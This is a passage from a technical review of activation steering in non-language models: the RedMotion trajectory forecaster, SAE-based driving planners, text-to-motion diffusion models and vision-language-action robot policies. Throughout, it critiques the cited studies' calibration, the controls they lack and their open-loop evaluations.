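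The convolutional SAE has the opposite problem. Its vector is too short, so τ has to run from about −200 to 150 to cover the same range. Taş and Wagner suspect activation shrinkage, in which the penalty that keeps an SAE sparse also pushes its activations toward zero, making the features and any vector built from them weaker than they should be. The results with JumpReLU, which counteracts shrinkage, support this, as the range of τ narrows to about −80 to 60 and R² rises from 0.383 to 0.861. The exact formula for R² is unclear, though. If R² were measured against the one-to-one line, the vector without JumpReLU should score far below zero, because at τ = −200 the line predicts a change of −200% and the actual change is −50%.

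The straightness index probably depends on units too. If the two axes keep their raw values, the Koopman curve is 100 units tall and only 0.14 wide, which makes it almost a vertical line. Any curve that rises through such a narrow strip without ever falling has a straightness of at least 0.998, however unevenly it rises. Of the three measures, only the Pearson correlation ignores the length of the vector. All seven vectors are about equally good on that measure, with correlations from 0.986 to 0.993.

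### What a straight curve proves

An engineer can use a straight calibration curve to look up the τ for a desired speed, but the curve is weaker evidence that the vector represents speed. In a smooth network, a small change to the hidden state produces a roughly proportional change in the output, so any direction that affects speed will give a straight line near τ = 0. It is more impressive that the line stays straight out to ±50%.

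Taş and Wagner did not test random vectors of the same length, which would show how unusual this result is. In 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±0.09 with the speed vector. If only the component along the speed vector affected speed, a random vector would need about eleven times the strength to produce the same change. If a test found that twice the strength was enough, the speed vector would be much less special than the curve suggests.

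Steering also moves the hidden states surprisingly far. A principal component normally has a length of one, so steering with the plain PCA vector at τ = 40 moves each hidden state by 40 units. The reported distance between class means on Waymo is 11.2 units, or 3.4 if that figure is already squared. Steering therefore moves a hidden state several times further than the typical gap between two classes, but changes speed by only about half, even though the high-speed class is more than twice as fast as the low-speed class. Later layers may scale the change down, or the vector may be only loosely related to the differences the model normally uses. Either way, the steered states are probably far from any that the decoder received in training. The forecasts still look sensible, which is to the method's credit, but they may not in every scene.

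The curve also appears to be an average over many scenes, so it could hide scenes where steering has no effect or the opposite effect. In Llama-2-7B, Braun and colleagues found that vectors that worked on average moved about a third of inputs in the wrong direction. Taş and Wagner do not report the same count, though it would be easy to make because the change in speed is available for every forecast.

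### Whether the sparse autoencoder helped

Replacing plain PCA with the 128-feature SAE raises the Pearson correlation from 0.988 to 0.993, so a straight line leaves 1.4% of the variation unexplained instead of 2.4%. The gain is small, and the curve was already nearly straight. Taş and Wagner give a single value for each vector, without error bars, and they chose 128 features because that size scored best out of six on these same measures. The other five sizes had correlations between 0.982 and 0.991.

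They conclude that the gain comes from sparse features being more distinct, but their own results suggest otherwise. The Koopman autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and still reaches 0.991, while the SAE whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights is sparse and scores slightly below plain PCA. More distinct features should also move the speed, acceleration and agent vectors apart, but with the SAE most of them moved closer together.

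The SAE's more practical advantage is that τ = −50 reduces speed by roughly 50%, so an operator can think of τ as a percentage. But multiplying the plain vector by a suitable constant would give it the same scale.

### Three controls or one

The speed, acceleration and agent vectors are nearly parallel. In the plain PCA analysis, the first component explains 73% of the variance in the speed differences, 68% for acceleration and 67% for agent type, so a single axis dominates each contrast set. The simplest interpretation is that Taş and Wagner's three vectors all mostly capture one strong "faster" direction in RedMotion.

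The vectors are not quite identical, so some specific control could remain. An acceleration vector at 11.5° from the speed vector has a component perpendicular to it that is 20% as long as the full acceleration vector. Steering with that component alone would show whether it has any effect. The shape of the forecast would also help, because a true acceleration control should barely change the first half-second and have a growing effect after that, while a speed control should change the whole path in proportion. Taş and Wagner did not publish a test that steers with each vector and measures every property, and without one there is no good reason to count three controls.

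The direction vector clearly differs from the speed vector but is not independent of it. The angle between them is 122.6°, a cosine similarity of −0.54, so a rightward push of 100 units of τ also pushes 54 units towards lower speed. If one unit of τ changes speed by about 1%, that alone would cut a vehicle's speed by about half.

The overlap with speed would explain both effects in the example of the left-turning vehicle, which came to a standstill when steered to the right at τ = 100 and sped up when steered to the left at τ = 10. The arithmetic for this explanation is only rough, because the example comes from Argoverse 2 and the calibration from Waymo. Taş and Wagner explain the two effects separately. They suggest that the vehicle stopped because the push to the right cancelled its left turn, and for the faster path they point out that drivers slow down before a bend and accelerate out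 of it.

There is a simple way to find out. Subtract from the direction vector its part along the speed vector, then steer with what is left:

v′ = v_dir − (v_dir · v_speed) v_speed

where both vectors have length one. If the vehicle still stops, the overlap with speed isn't the cause, and the explanation that Taş and Wagner give becomes more likely.

### Where steering failed

Steering failed most clearly on Argoverse 2. Taş and Wagner trained a RedMotion model on that dataset with Waymo's window lengths, then used plain PCA to make a speed vector for it. The vector's calibration curve has a Pearson correlation of 0.877 and an R² of 0.275, compared with 0.988 and 0.969 on Waymo. No setting of τ reduced the speed by more than 3%.

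Because the curve never reaches −50%, its scores were computed over τ from −10 to 10 instead of over a fixed range of speeds, so the scores for the two datasets are not fully comparable. The 3% limit doesn't depend on that choice, and it matters more because a speed control that can hardly slow anything down is of little use for driving.

Taş and Wagner suspect that contrasting low with high speed worked poorly on Argoverse 2 because of the dataset's different mix of speeds. They contrasted low with moderate speed instead. That choice can't explain why steering failed, since the same contrast works very well on Waymo (Pearson 0.994, R² 0.987). Part of the limit may come from the half of Argoverse 2 samples that are stationary, since a stationary road user can't slow down. Noisy labels could also contribute.

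The examples of strong braking at τ = −20 and of a vehicle coming to a standstill are also from Argoverse 2. They don't contradict the 3% limit, because they use different vectors and presumably the model with the full five seconds of history. But a reader who saw only these examples would expect slowing down to be easy.

A second failure occurred on Waymo itself, when Taş and Wagner tried other definitions of slow and fast:

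| Classes in the contrast set | Pearson | R² | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 km/h and above 50 km/h | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Below 25 km/h and 25 to 50 km/h | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| 25 to 50 km/h and above 50 km/h | 0.355 | −0.734 | 0.533 |

Contrasting moderate with high speed gives a vector that barely works. If the hidden states had a single straight axis for speed, contrasting any two well-separated speed ranges should give the same direction. Both successful vectors contrast the low-speed class with a faster one, and the low-speed class includes nearly all the pedestrians as well as crawling traffic. The "speed" vector may be closer to a contrast between road users that are hardly moving and vehicles that are driving normally. It still changes predicted speeds over a wide range, but a vector for fast roads built from fast-road recordings would not be usable.

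PCA could be responsible instead. It picks the axis along which the differences vary most, and between two groups of moving vehicles that axis might represent turning rather than speed. A quick check would be to steer with the difference of means between the same two classes, which doesn't depend on finding the largest variation. If that worked well, PCA would be the problem, and the hidden states could still have a straight speed axis.

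### Does probe accuracy predict control?

Taş and Wagner argue that precise control vectors require hidden states in which the classes are easy to separate, and they head one of their tables with the claim that higher probing accuracy "enables" higher linearity. In that table, steering works well on Waymo, where the speed probe is more accurate, and badly on Argoverse 2. Two datasets can't establish a relationship, especially when they also differ in how many road users are stationary, how clean the labels seem to be and which classes went into the vector.

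Another of their experiments is a better test because it uses only Waymo data. RedMotion's motion encoder has three modules, and probes are about equally accurate after each, but steering works less well with a vector from the first. The Pearson correlation is 0.993 and R² is 0.984 with a vector from the last module, 0.992 and 0.980 with one from the middle module, and 0.959 and 0.654 with one from the first. Units may again explain some of the drop in R², but they don't explain the lower correlation. So hidden states with similar probe accuracy can yield vectors that differ in how well they steer.

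This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found in language models, where linear probes were among the best at detecting a concept and among the worst at steering towards it. Separable classes may well be necessary for a good vector, but they don't seem to be sufficient.

### The test with halved speeds

Taş and Wagner also tried to show that steering is useful. Forecasters lose accuracy when traffic differs from their training data, for example because drivers in a new area are more cautious. To imitate such a difference, they stretched the first half of each future path in the Waymo validation recordings over the full duration, so that every road user follows the original route at half the speed. They ran RedMotion on these recordings without retraining, using the SAE speed vector at τ = −50, the value the calibration curve gives for a 50% reduction in speed.

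The two displacement errors use whichever of the six predicted paths is closest to the recorded path. The average displacement error (minADE) is the mean distance between those two paths, and the final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between their endpoints. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends close enough to the recorded endpoint, and the overlap rate is how often a predicted path runs into another road user.

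| Steering strength | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.271 | 4.617 | 0.580 | 0.220 |
| τ = −30 | 1.685 | 2.870 | 0.224 | 0.179 |
| τ = −50 | 1.174 | 1.798 | 0.236 | 0.174 |
| τ = −70 | 1.808 | 2.035 | 0.302 | 0.189 |

At τ = −50, the average error falls by 64% and the miss rate by 59%. Steering by too little or too much is still better than not steering, so the vector doesn't need an exact setting to be useful. The τ from the calibration curve is the best on most measures, which is good evidence that the curve holds for the model's forecasts in general.

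(The full results also include Brier versions of both errors, which take the model's confidence into account. *RetroMotion* (2025), a later forecaster from the same institutes in Karlsruhe, defines the Brier version of minFDE as minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the confidence in the path. This can add at most 1. The reported Brier scores exceed the plain errors by between 1.6 and 5.6, so they must follow some other definition, and they are hard to interpret.)

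The test is a flawed simulation of cautious drivers because it slows only the future and leaves the recorded past, which is the model's input, at its original speed. A car that has been travelling at 12 m/s suddenly continues at 6 m/s, which no real car could do. Cautious drivers would already be slow in the recorded past, so a forecaster would pick up much of the difference from its input without any help. Because the test removes this information, it favours a method that restores it.

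Taş and Wagner also knew the size of the correction in advance, because they had halved the speeds themselves and could look up −50% on the curve. In a new city, someone would first have to estimate how much slower the traffic is, perhaps separately for cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

The most important missing comparison is with simply rescaling the forecasts. If the model predicts that a car will be at position f(t) after t seconds, using f(t/2) instead makes the forecast follow the same path at half the speed. This takes one line of code and doesn't involve the model's hidden states.

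How well this would do is easy to work out. Call the original recorded path x(t), so that the slowed recording is x(t/2). The error of the rescaled forecast at time t is then

‖f(t/2) − x(t/2)‖

which is the error of the ordinary forecast at time t/2. Averaged over eight seconds, it equals the model's ordinary error over the first four seconds. Forecasts are more accurate over four seconds than over eight, so on this test the rescaled forecasts should be better than the model's normal performance on unmodified data. Taş and Wagner report neither figure next to the steering results, but it would be remarkable if steering won. Rescaling applies to the forecast exactly the distortion that they applied to the recordings.

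Steering could have an advantage over rescaling in real traffic, where driving more slowly can also change what a driver does. Someone driving at half the speed might stop at a light they would otherwise have passed, or let another car go first. A steered model could take this into account because its decoder combines the altered motion with the map, the lights and the other road users, all of which rescaling ignores. In the halved recordings, however, everyone keeps to their original route, and adapting to the scene can only increase the error. A fairer test would use recordings from a place where people drive more slowly, and would compare steering with both rescaling and brief retraining.

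Steering adds less than a millisecond to a forecast that takes about 50 milliseconds. Taş and Wagner estimate that the perception system, which has to run first, takes around 40 milliseconds, so the total stays below the 100 milliseconds they give as the usual limit for real-time driving.

### Later work

No independent group seems to have published a replication. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *RetroMotion*, which shares a code repository with *Words in Motion*. *RetroMotion* cites the control vectors as a way to instruct a model at run time, but uses a different method.

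The RetroMotion model forecasts in two stages. It first predicts paths for each road user separately, then feeds them back into the network to produce joint forecasts for pairs of road users that interact. On Waymo's interactive validation scenes, using the first-stage paths directly as the joint forecast gives a mean average precision (the main score, where higher is better) of 0.180. Adding the second stage raises it to 0.244.

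A user gives an instruction by changing a first-stage path, for example by moving it to a different goal, and the second stage computes the final forecast from the changed path. *RetroMotion* reports that ordinary training is enough for the model to follow these goals and to adapt simple instructions about direction to the scene.

Unlike a vector, an edited path needs no contrast set or calibration curve, because the instruction is already in metres, and changing the path's direction doesn't accidentally change the speed. Like steering, and unlike plain rescaling, path editing lets the network fit the result to the road and other traffic. But it needs a model with a second stage that takes paths as input, whereas a vector can be added to any forecaster whose hidden states are accessible. The user must also be able to draw the desired change as a path. This is easy for "turn left" or "drive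 at half the speed", which are the properties Taş and Wagner chose, and harder for something like "drive nervously". Vectors might be more useful for properties like nervousness, but nobody has yet tested them on such properties in a motion forecaster.

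## Driving planners and human-body animation

A forecaster predicts what other road users will do, while a planner chooses the car's own path. In an end-to-end planner, one neural network turns camera images into that path, without separate modules for detecting objects and predicting traffic. Two papers from 2026 train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on such planners, then alter individual features to see how the path changes. Models that animate human bodies look equally suited to steering, but hardly anyone seems to have tried it.

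### A planner with one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) built a small planner without a language model. It receives an image from the front camera, the car's own movement over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). A vision network converts the image into 1,024 tokens, while the past movement and the instruction are combined into one extra token of 384 numbers, called the query. Four transformer blocks then update the query by letting it attend to the image. Almost everything that determines the plan therefore passes through a single hidden state, which makes it a convenient place for a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

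The network produces 50 candidate five-second paths from the final query. A scorer estimates how far each is from the path the human driver took, and the planner picks the one with the lowest estimate. On Waymo recordings, the chosen path is on average 1.40 metres from the driver's, slightly closer than the paths chosen by three comparable planners (1.48 to 1.50 metres).

The network outputs accelerations and turning rates, which fixed equations of motion convert into positions. In every candidate path the car moves in the direction it faces, so steering cannot make it slide sideways. Impossible paths can still occur because the equations allow a turning rate of up to 1 radian per second at any speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that rate requires a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², which is about twice gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 1 m/s, it gives a turning radius of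 one metre.

### What the feature clusters recover

Gagvani and colleagues trained one SAE for each transformer block. Each SAE has 384 features, the same number as the hidden state has dimensions, and keeps only the 24 strongest active at once. For the last block, they dropped features that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than half of the scenes, then linked any two features that tended to be active in the same scenes. This produced four clusters: slow or stationary driving with a "straight" instruction, fast straight driving, slow left turns, and slow right turns. When they assigned each of 106,360 validation scenes to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time.

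The planner receives the route instruction as an input, so this result shows only that the last block still encodes it in an easily separated form. Accuracy is also uneven, at 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right. These figures imply that roughly 78% to 89% of the scenes are straight, so always answering "straight" would be that accurate. Weighting the three instructions equally gives an accuracy of 93%. The clusters also separate slow from fast driving, which is more interesting because they were formed without labels for speed or route instruction.

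Gagvani and colleagues tested whether the features merely repeat the planner's non-visual inputs by running 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two standard histories, one stopped and one driving at about 6 m/s. The instruction, the history and their interaction explain 67% of the variation in the features. The image explains the rest, mostly in combination with the other inputs. In one example, after an image editor turned a green traffic light red, several features changed sharply and the planned path became a stop.

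### Turning single features up

The steering test raises one feature and leaves the others alone:

zᵢ ← max(0, zᵢ + α·sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a typical size for that feature's activation and α is 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. The decoder turns the altered features back into a query, and the planner continues from there. In effect, this adds the feature's decoder direction to the reconstructed query as a control vector with strength α·sᵢ. Gagvani and colleagues tested 340 features, generally in the 64 scenes where each was naturally most active. The table gives the best feature they found for each of three properties of the plan.

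| Property | Change at α = 2, in standard deviations | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | +0.72 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Final sideways position | +0.43 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Curvature | +0.47 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Monotonicity is the average rank correlation between α and the property, and consistency is the share of scenes that respond in the same direction as the average. Selectivity is the share of the feature's total effect on six measured properties that falls on the intended one.

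Braking and sideways position respond reliably, and the consistency column gives a scene-by-scene count, which is missing for the speed vector in RedMotion. Curvature is much less reliable because a third of scenes don't follow the average. All three rows somewhat overstate the effects because they show the best of several hundred features, measured on the same scenes used to choose them. Gagvani and colleagues tested only increases, since SAE activations can't go below zero. They explicitly decline to assume that turning a feature down would have the opposite effect, so it is not yet known whether one feature could move this planner's path both ways.

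What a feature responds to only weakly predicts what it does, just as a good probe in a language model is not necessarily a good control. Gagvani and colleagues measured how strongly features reacted when the image editor added a stop sign, a pedestrian or a red light, and compared this with the change in braking when they raised the same features by hand. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, with a correlation of only 0.17. The feature that best controls braking belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, whose most typical scenes have slightly less braking than average. An engineer who looked for a brake control among the features that respond to red lights would probably have missed it.

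All of these tests are open loop, meaning that the car never carries out the altered plan and the next image comes from the recording regardless of the plan. In a real car, a small sideways shift that looks harmless in one plan could take the car out of its lane if the planner repeated it several times a second. The planner might also correct the shift once the camera showed the lane markings getting closer.

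### A better choice among the same paths

Gagvani and colleagues also used the SAE to improve the planner. They trained an adapter, a small extra network that predicts the scorer's error from the SAE features, a candidate path and the path's original score. Using these predictions to correct the scores reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres from a base of 1.40 metres.

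Most of this gain is possible without the SAE. An adapter given the raw query instead of the features achieved 2.74%, and one with a new encoder of the same size, trained from scratch for this task, achieved 2.86%. The sparse features therefore add about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, or roughly one centimetre, and there are no error bars to show whether that difference would repeat. The adapter also only reads the features, using them to choose differently among the same 50 paths. Its success is evidence that the features contain useful information about the scene, but it doesn't show whether they can steer the planner.

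### Removing features from a larger planner

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two existing planners, GTRS and iPad. Their main results concern GTRS, which scores many candidate paths using separate outputs for aims such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They placed an SAE with 256 features just before these outputs. At that point the model has one hidden state per candidate path, so a feature can be active for one path and inactive for another in the same scene.

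They named the features by looking at the scenes where each was most active, and used heatmaps of the camera image as further evidence. Some groups of features respond to intersections and lane markings, others to straight roads or to following another vehicle. One feature responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In a scene where the car could have turned left but went straight, this feature was highly active and counted against the chosen path.

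Motzkus and Bernhard then estimated how much each feature influences each output. They found that the features for a car ahead affect every output, including the one for traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data, since a car close in front often means both cars are waiting at a light. Steering with such a feature to make the planner keep more distance would also change its output for traffic lights.

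For the intervention, they set three features to zero in every scene. They chose the first because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it and also influential. They did not base the choice on what the features represent. Zeroing differs from adding a control vector because it removes however much of the feature is present and does nothing when the feature is inactive.

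| Score (higher is better) | With SAE | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score rises by 0.096 relative to the planner with the SAE inserted, but by only 0.069 relative to the original planner, which scores 0.524, because inserting the SAE lowers the score. The planner also becomes more cautious. It leaves the road less often, has fewer collisions and makes 16% less progress. Giving progress less weight in the choice of path might have had a similar effect without an SAE, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't report that comparison.

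The paper's table of SAEs gives a stronger reason for doubt. With no features zeroed, SAEs of the same type but different sizes gave overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552. The best, with 1,024 features, beat the original planner by 0.028, even though its only effect was to reconstruct the planner's hidden states imperfectly. Because undirected changes move the score this much, the result needs a control that zeroes three features at random, repeated many times. The improvement is real on this benchmark, but without that control it is hard to say how much of it comes from having found the right features.

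The test wasn't closed loop either, although Motzkus and Bernhard use the phrase "closed-loop behavior" when they introduce the intervention. Their benchmark, NAVSIM, scores the planned path within a recorded scene, and their introduction classes it as open loop. The gain is in the benchmark's objective measures, not just in the model's own scores for its paths.

### How text-to-motion models generate movement

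A text-to-motion model takes a description, such as "a person jumps forward three times", and produces a sequence of body poses. The overview *Text-driven Motion Generation* (2025) says the movement must match the words, obey physics, stay balanced and have smooth transitions. In HumanML3D, the most common dataset, 263 numbers describe the body in each frame.

Many of these models are diffusion transformers. Generation starts with a sequence of random noise and often takes about 50 steps. At each step, the model predicts the clean movement, and the sampler mixes back in a smaller amount of noise. This design comes from *Human Motion Diffusion Model* (Tevet, Raab and colleagues, 2022). Because that model predicts the movement itself rather than the noise, the researchers could penalise physical faults during training, including errors in how the feet meet the ground.

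Human-motion generators are usually controlled with a text description. The model converts the description into embeddings, which every frame can use through attention. This works well for single actions but poorly for combinations. For example, if the description is "a person hops forward while raising their arms", the model may generate the hop but leave the arms down.

Sala, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAct*, correct this with attention guidance. They pick a word that the model is neglecting and define a loss that is low when all N frames attend to it:

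L = (1/N) · Σ (1 − Aᵢ)²

where Aᵢ is the attention from frame i to the word. Then they repeatedly adjust the noisy movement in the direction that reduces L, and let generation continue. The weights stay fixed, as in activation steering, but the method changes the noisy movement and not a hidden state, and it computes a new adjustment for every sample.

Guidance worked best in layers 3 to 5 of 8 and only during the first one to three of 50 steps, when the overall structure of the movement forms. Using the same word type, layer and steps for every prompt hardly helped. On difficult prompts, it reduced a measure of the distance between text and movement only from 110.6 to 106.0, while choosing the settings separately for each prompt reduced it to 85.2. Part of that larger drop occurs because the full method generates several versions and keeps the one with the smallest distance. Without this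 search, the distance is 96.1. Viewer votes provide more independent evidence. Over 80% favored MultiAct, although there were only 28 comparisons. The full method takes about six times as long as ordinary generation.

Animators also need to specify where a body goes. In *Back to Raw Motion*, Chen, Do and Kim (2026) describe several approaches: fixing some joints or frames and letting the model fill in the rest, guiding the sampler towards a target position, and training an extra control branch. Trained modules for trajectories include MaskControl, KV-Control and OmniControl (2024), which aims to control any joint at any time. Chen and colleagues' own model keeps the given parts of a movement exactly. Control vectors offer little advantage over these tools for setting a path or the position of a hand. They are more promising for style, such as a tired or nervous walk, which an animator can't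 specify with coordinates.

### Control vectors in human animation

Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no paper that adds control vectors or SAE features to the hidden states of a text-to-motion model. Such work may have been published elsewhere, so this is good but not conclusive evidence of a gap. Little is known about what happens inside these models. *Towards Arbitrary Motion Completing via Hierarchical Continuous Representation* (2025) describes the link between words and movement in their attention layers as underexplored.

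Directions for editing movement are an older idea. *MoDi* (2022) looked for directions that change one attribute, such as speed or style, in the latent space of a motion generator that takes no text. *MotionCLIP* (2022) added and subtracted latent codes to combine the upper body of one action with the lower body of another. Both edit the compact code from which a decoder builds the whole movement, rather than an intermediate hidden state.

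The closest recent work is *Motion Style Slider* (Liao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which passes a neutral and a stylised performance of the same action through a separate, frozen motion encoder and subtracts the neutral embedding from the stylised one. The slider then adds this style direction, multiplied by α, to the neutral embedding. A control vector uses the same arithmetic, but here the sum is a conditioning input to the generator, not one of its hidden states. Liao and colleagues had to train additional layers to make the generator follow this input, with loss terms that reward a steady increase in style as α grows.

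In a study with 11 participants, average ratings of style strength rose from 3.92 to 4.61 to 5.18 out of 7 as the slider's α increased from 0.5 to 1.5. With an earlier method, they stayed around 3.5. Participants' ratings put the three strengths in the right order for three of six movements with the slider and for none with the earlier method, but with so few movements, none of the differences was statistically significant. The slider also scored better on automatic measures of control, but these are less convincing because they rely on the same encoder that guided its training.

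Liao and colleagues tried both the difference between the two performances at hand and the average difference between a style and neutral movement, which is the difference of means. On a dataset with 33 styles, a classifier recognised the intended style in 14% of cases with the difference between the two performances and in 6% with the average. A style may look different in a kick than in a walk, in which case one fixed control vector per style would be too crude.

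*Motion Diffusion Autoencoders* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a diffusion model's own representations are mostly noise and therefore unsuitable for changing attributes. That argument concerns the noisy movement passed from step to step. A transformer's hidden states differ because the model has to compute a clean movement from the noise, and researchers have steered image generators through such states.

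### What a test would need

Tired and energetic walking would make a good first contrast set. The easiest way to build one is to generate movements from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, but the resulting vector might represent only the presence of that word. Recorded walks avoid this problem because the prompt can stay the same for both styles. An experimenter can add noise to each recording, run the model on it with a neutral prompt, and average the hidden states over the frames.

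Tired people also walk more slowly, so a vector computed from unmatched pairs could turn out to be another speed vector. *Walk Like This* (2026), which trains a style encoder for simulated characters, defines content as the path of the body over the ground and style as everything else. Pairs that follow the same path at the same speed would differ only in style. Results from language models suggest collecting at least 200 pairs.

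The middle layers of the network are a reasonable place to start, because attention guidance worked there. The right denoising steps are harder to guess. The early steps settle which action the body performs, but a drooping posture or heavy footfall could take shape later, so the test should compare steering at early steps, at late steps and at all steps. The simplest option to try is computing a vector at the first step and reusing it throughout, as *SHIFT* (2026) does for image generators.

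Many diffusion models add a complication by running twice at each step, once with the text and once without, and combining the two outputs:

output = w·(with text) + (1 − w)·(without text)

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that under classifier-free guidance, a vector's effect depends on which run receives it. With w = 2.5, a change to the output of the run with text is multiplied by 2.5, while the same change to the run without text is multiplied by −1.5, which pushes the result in the opposite direction. If both outputs change equally, the result changes by the same amount. An experimenter who doesn't record which run received the vector can't interpret the steering strength.

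The test should measure style in physical terms, such as how far the trunk leans, how high the feet lift and how widely the arms swing, and plot each against steering strength. It should measure foot sliding separately, as the distance a foot moves along the floor from one frame to the next while in contact with it. If a vector changes the stride but not the speed of the body over the ground, the feet will slide, and this distance will rise well before a viewer would call the movement broken. The standard measure of overall realism is the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of generated movements with those of real ones. The real movements should be recordings of tired walking, because even a perfect tired walk would score badly against ordinary walking.

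A vector that makes a walk look tired has to beat three simple alternatives. Random vectors of the same length would show whether any push of that size has the same effect, and playing a neutral walk at 80% speed would show how much of the effect is only slowness. The third alternative, which motion forecasters don't offer, is to write "tired" in the prompt. A vector could still control the strength of the style better than a prompt. Liao and colleagues note that most text-to-motion systems control which action a person performs but offer little control over how strong a style is, and directors in game studios ask for styles to be made a bit weaker or much stronger.

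## Robot policies built on language models

A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Engineers build a vision-language-action (VLA) model by taking a pretrained vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and training it further on robot recordings until it outputs actions. Its input is a camera image, an instruction such as "place penguin in basket" and often the current positions of the robot's joints. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), each of the model's tokens represents an image patch, a word of the instruction or part of the next action.

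OpenVLA and π0-FAST output movements the way a language model outputs text, one token at a time. Rarely used tokens stand for numerical commands. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, have a separate transformer, called the action expert, that refines random noise into a short stretch of smooth movement.

Unlike the traffic forecasters, a VLA model contains a language model that has been further trained on robot data. An experimenter can therefore search for control vectors by looking for ones associated with particular words.

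### Value vectors and the words they promote

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did exactly this. They started from the feed-forward network inside each layer. Its first half computes a long list of neuron activations f(x) from the input x, and its second half multiplies that list by a fixed matrix, so the output is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows:

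FFN(x) = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

The rows wᵢ are part of the model's weights, so they stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Each row is a value vector, the direction that one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors, and finding them doesn't require a contrast set.

A value vector is the same size as a hidden state, so the experimenter can feed it to the final step that turns hidden states into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens then label the vector. One value vector in π0 gives "tough", "strength" and "toughness", and another gives Spanish first names. Häon and colleagues checked ten random vectors per layer for patterns, counting a vector as having one if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens had something in common. They found patterns about as often in π0 as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it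 was built from, although π0 outputs only actions.

These labels survive robot training, but that is weak evidence that π0 uses them. If π0 stopped using a neuron during that training, the neuron's value vector would no longer be updated, so it would keep its old label.

To steer, Häon and colleagues choose a group S of neurons with similar words, such as "slow" or "up", and set their activations to a fixed number α on every pass through the model. The change to the layer's output works out as

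Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

The term α·Σwᵢ is an ordinary control vector. The rest subtracts what those neurons were already contributing, so the steering effect is weaker when their activations are close to α.

### "Fast" and "slow" in simulation

The simulated tests used OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of household jobs for a robot arm. Häon and colleagues picked groups of 10 or 20 "fast" and "slow" neurons by hand, tried values of α from 2 to 20, and ran ten rollouts (complete attempts) per task and setting. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in one setting.

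The paper reports that all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant. But the effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one comparison showed a tiny difference in the wrong direction. Because each comparison is between "fast" and "slow", we can't tell from the 27.73% figure whether the "fast" group sped the arm up or the "slow" group held it back.

For "up", Häon and colleagues used neurons from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. The average displacement was 0.007 with early layers, 0.086 with late layers and 0.098 with all layers. Late layers had about twelve times the effect of early ones, but rollouts varied so much that the gap is only 0.38 standard deviations. The direction of the movement is also unclear, because the paper measures displacement along an axis it calls Y, while later work on the same simulator uses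 z for height. If the Y axis is horizontal, the "up" neurons moved the arm sideways.

### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model had never been trained on this setup, so Häon and colleagues first adapted two copies with their own recordings. One copy learned from 75 recordings of a toy penguin going into a basket, split equally among low, medium and high lifts. The other learned from 120 recordings of a toy seal going onto a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the recordings taught the model to move low or slowly without linking either to a word. If boosting "low" neurons lowers the arm, the link between the word and the movement must come from earlier training.

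Each condition consisted of ten rollouts with six neurons raised with a coefficient of 10. The comparisons were the unsteered model, the model with six random neurons raised by the same amount, and the model with the word added before the instruction ("low place penguin in basket").

The "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the slowest movement. The "high", "fast" and random neurons gave results much like the unsteered model. Changing the prompt had a weaker effect than steering. The random comparison makes it unlikely that just any push of this size would have lowered the arm, though it rests on a single random choice of neurons.

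Häon and colleagues suggest that the "high" and "fast" interventions failed because the model's default was already high and fast. That is possible, but a model trained on equal numbers of low, medium and high lifts would probably default to a medium height.

In the speed test, the researchers computed both steered and unsteered actions at every step but executed only the unsteered ones, so the test was not closed loop and steering never slowed the arm. The result shows only what the model would have commanded at each point of an ordinary trajectory. If the steered actions had been executed, the policy might have sped up again to compensate once the arm fell behind. In the height test, the researchers did execute the steered actions, so the "low" effect is better supported than the "slow" one. "Slow" is also a loose label, because three of its six neurons have "safe" and its variants as their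 top words.

The prompt comparison puts prompting at somewhat of a disadvantage. Each copy of the model had just been trained on one or two fixed sentences, so it was unlikely to respond much to changes in the wording.

### Directions fitted to behaviour

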